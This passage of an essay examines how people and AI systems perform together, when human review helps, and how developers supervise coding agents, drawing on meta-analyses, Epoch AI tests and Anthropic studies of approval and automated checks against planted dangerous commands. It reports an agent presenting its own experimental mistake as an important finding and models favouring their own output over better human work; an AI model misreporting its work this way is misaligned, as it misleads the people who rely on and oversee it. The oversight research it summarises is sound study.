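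The last two rows explain much of the average. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same researchers tested detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

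Results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better (0.19), but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In a creative task, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments both did the whole task and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference.

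Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any one product will perform. All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and few involved anything like a current language model. AI has since overtaken most people on many more tasks. If the pattern has held, combinations of people and AI should now do worse than the AI alone on a larger share of decisions.

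Newer comparisons are scarce and don't all fit that prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' study, for example, students with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better on ten law-school questions than the AI did alone. But the group was small, and the model was far less accurate on those questions than the best models are on most tests.

### When a person's corrections help

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. In the bird experiment, people and the AI together were right 17 percentage points more often than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures. With the hotel reviews, people introduced four more mistakes per 100 reviews than they corrected.

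Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of its right ones. Her review helps if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*,

which means that

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

For an AI that is 95% accurate, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. If she fixes 20 of them, she can spoil at most 19 of the 950 right answers and still improve accuracy.

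| Accuracy of the AI | How many times likelier she must be to fix than to spoil | Right answers she can spoil if she fixes half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

Ruth, the careful volunteer at the tenants' advice centre, rejected 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. She is therefore 16 times as likely to fix an answer as to spoil one. That was easily good enough when the chatbot was 80% accurate. With a chatbot that is 95% accurate, the same habits would give

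95 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.05 × 95 = 94.25%,

slightly worse than if she had stayed at home. Her judgement would be as good as before, but the chatbot would give her many more right answers to spoil and far fewer wrong ones to fix.

Ruth could still help by reviewing only some of the answers. Suppose the chatbot's confidence is high for 90 of every 100 answers, of which 99% are right, and low for the other ten, of which 59% are right. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. For her review of the ten low-confidence answers to help, Ruth needs to be only about 1.4 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If she reviews those ten and accepts the rest, about 98% of the final answers are right, for a tenth of the work. This figure is optimistic because questions that are hard for the chatbot may be hard for her too. The approach also requires a chatbot whose confidence reliably separates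 its weak answers from its strong ones.

The inequality also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If letting a wrong answer through does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the threshold for a 95% accurate AI falls from 19 to 1.9, and Ruth should go back to reviewing everything. A hospital might sensibly let a pharmacist block doses even if she blocks more good ones than bad ones, because a blocked dose usually leads to a phone call, while a bad dose might kill a patient.

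### Where agents still need human judgement

The inequality describes a reviewer who accepts or replaces a single answer. An agent might work for hours and produce a report, chart or program that is good in some respects and unusable in others.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and planning an experiment. Each model received about the same context as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

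Work that meets most of the requirements can still be unacceptable. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all 20 only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. (Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task may fail several at once.) Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it.

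The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to decide what mattered. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor would have helped more by asking whether the result came from a mistake in the experiment than by checking the arithmetic. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but drew a cluttered one, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

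In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard either. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave the final check to the model that did the task.

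Epoch's tests are small and reflect the taste of one organisation. The Remote Labor Index is broader, with 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work, and an agent's score is the share judged at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the best agent's score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Since about 84% of results still fall short, a client would still need somebody to identify the successful ones.

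Both tests measure agents working alone, so they show that full automation would currently fail at most of this work, but not how much a supervisor would improve the results. The range of tasks that can be automated is also growing. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### How people supervise agents

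Software developers have the most experience of supervising agents. Sheridan's work on supervision mostly concerned machines that carried out goals or instructions people had specified. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts his framework to coding agents, which decide much more about how to do a task. The resulting division of labour looks rather like the one in Shneiderman's camera example. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

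Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could reflect better judgement about when to intervene, but the people who kept using the agent may also have been different from the start.

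Knowledge of the subject seems to help as well. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, an "expert" is someone who understands the task, such as an accountant who knows which rules a program must enforce, even if she can't write code. A typical instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. A language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link between the two may come from how it rated them.

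Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about the code their agents wrote and the actions the agents asked to take, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. An action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code, for example by deleting data.

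Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more cautious. Of those who had heard of such problems, 70% often approved some kind of action without scrutiny, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents.

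Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't bad in itself. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

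| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If people behaved the same way with the check in place, also requiring their approval would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than a percentage point, and it would interrupt them constantly.

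This is strong evidence that approving every step is a poor form of control, but weaker evidence that people can't supervise agents. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it didn't report how many *safe* commands the check would have blocked, which is needed to apply the correction inequality. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change to an important live system could do serious damage.

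Many developers would rather not approve every step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and one interviewee said that following it too closely turned him from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. But 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent before it produces anything to check, when they configure it and plan the task.

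Supervising agents is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the respondents' answers called for firm limits, visible actions or mistakes that people could undo. Being able to undo mistakes reduces the harm they do, because users can reverse them later instead of having to catch them immediately.

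### Reasons that would survive a more accurate AI

If an AI became so accurate at some task that no person could improve its decisions, there would be no reason to have someone check each one. There would also be little reason to preserve human skill as a backup, since nobody would need to take over. Both reasons depend on the AI's performance, so they will weaken at different times for different tasks, as they already have for Epoch's basic charts.

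Uncertainty about performance is a separate reason to keep people involved. Even if an AI is more accurate than people, somebody has to establish that, and check it again whenever conditions change. But this requires tests, records and independent oversight, which people can provide without approving individual decisions.

A more accurate AI would still need someone to choose its aims, because an AI can be accurate only relative to some standard. It might predict with certainty that a tenant would win £150 if she took her landlord to court, but she would still have to decide whether £150 is worth a quarrel with someone who lives downstairs. A critic could reply that an AI might eventually predict which choice she would regret less. Whether she would then lose anything by letting it decide depends on whether only the outcome matters or also that people run their own lives, and better technology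 can't settle that.

People likewise still play the piano despite automation, because the point is to do it themselves. Some people feel similarly about writing their own letters or understanding their own code.

The argument from responsibility holds only in part. If people want someone to blame so that mistakes lead to better designs, they need this less when there are fewer mistakes. But even an accurate system makes decisions that leave someone worse off, such as who gets a scarce hospital bed, and that person may reasonably want a human who can be questioned and, if necessary, removed. This requires an identifiable person or organisation to answer for the system, but no one has to approve each decision. A carmaker, for example, can be liable for an airbag that no one at the company set off.

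Requiring human approval for reasons other than performance can also lead to more errors. Suppose an AI sets drug doses correctly 99.9% of the time alone and 99.5% of the time when doctors can overrule it. Letting doctors overrule it would mean 40 more wrong doses for every 10,000 patients. Anyone who defends this control for the sake of responsibility has to explain why it justifies those errors. It might be better to let the patient and doctor choose the goal of treatment, let the AI set the dose, and hold the hospital responsible for the result.
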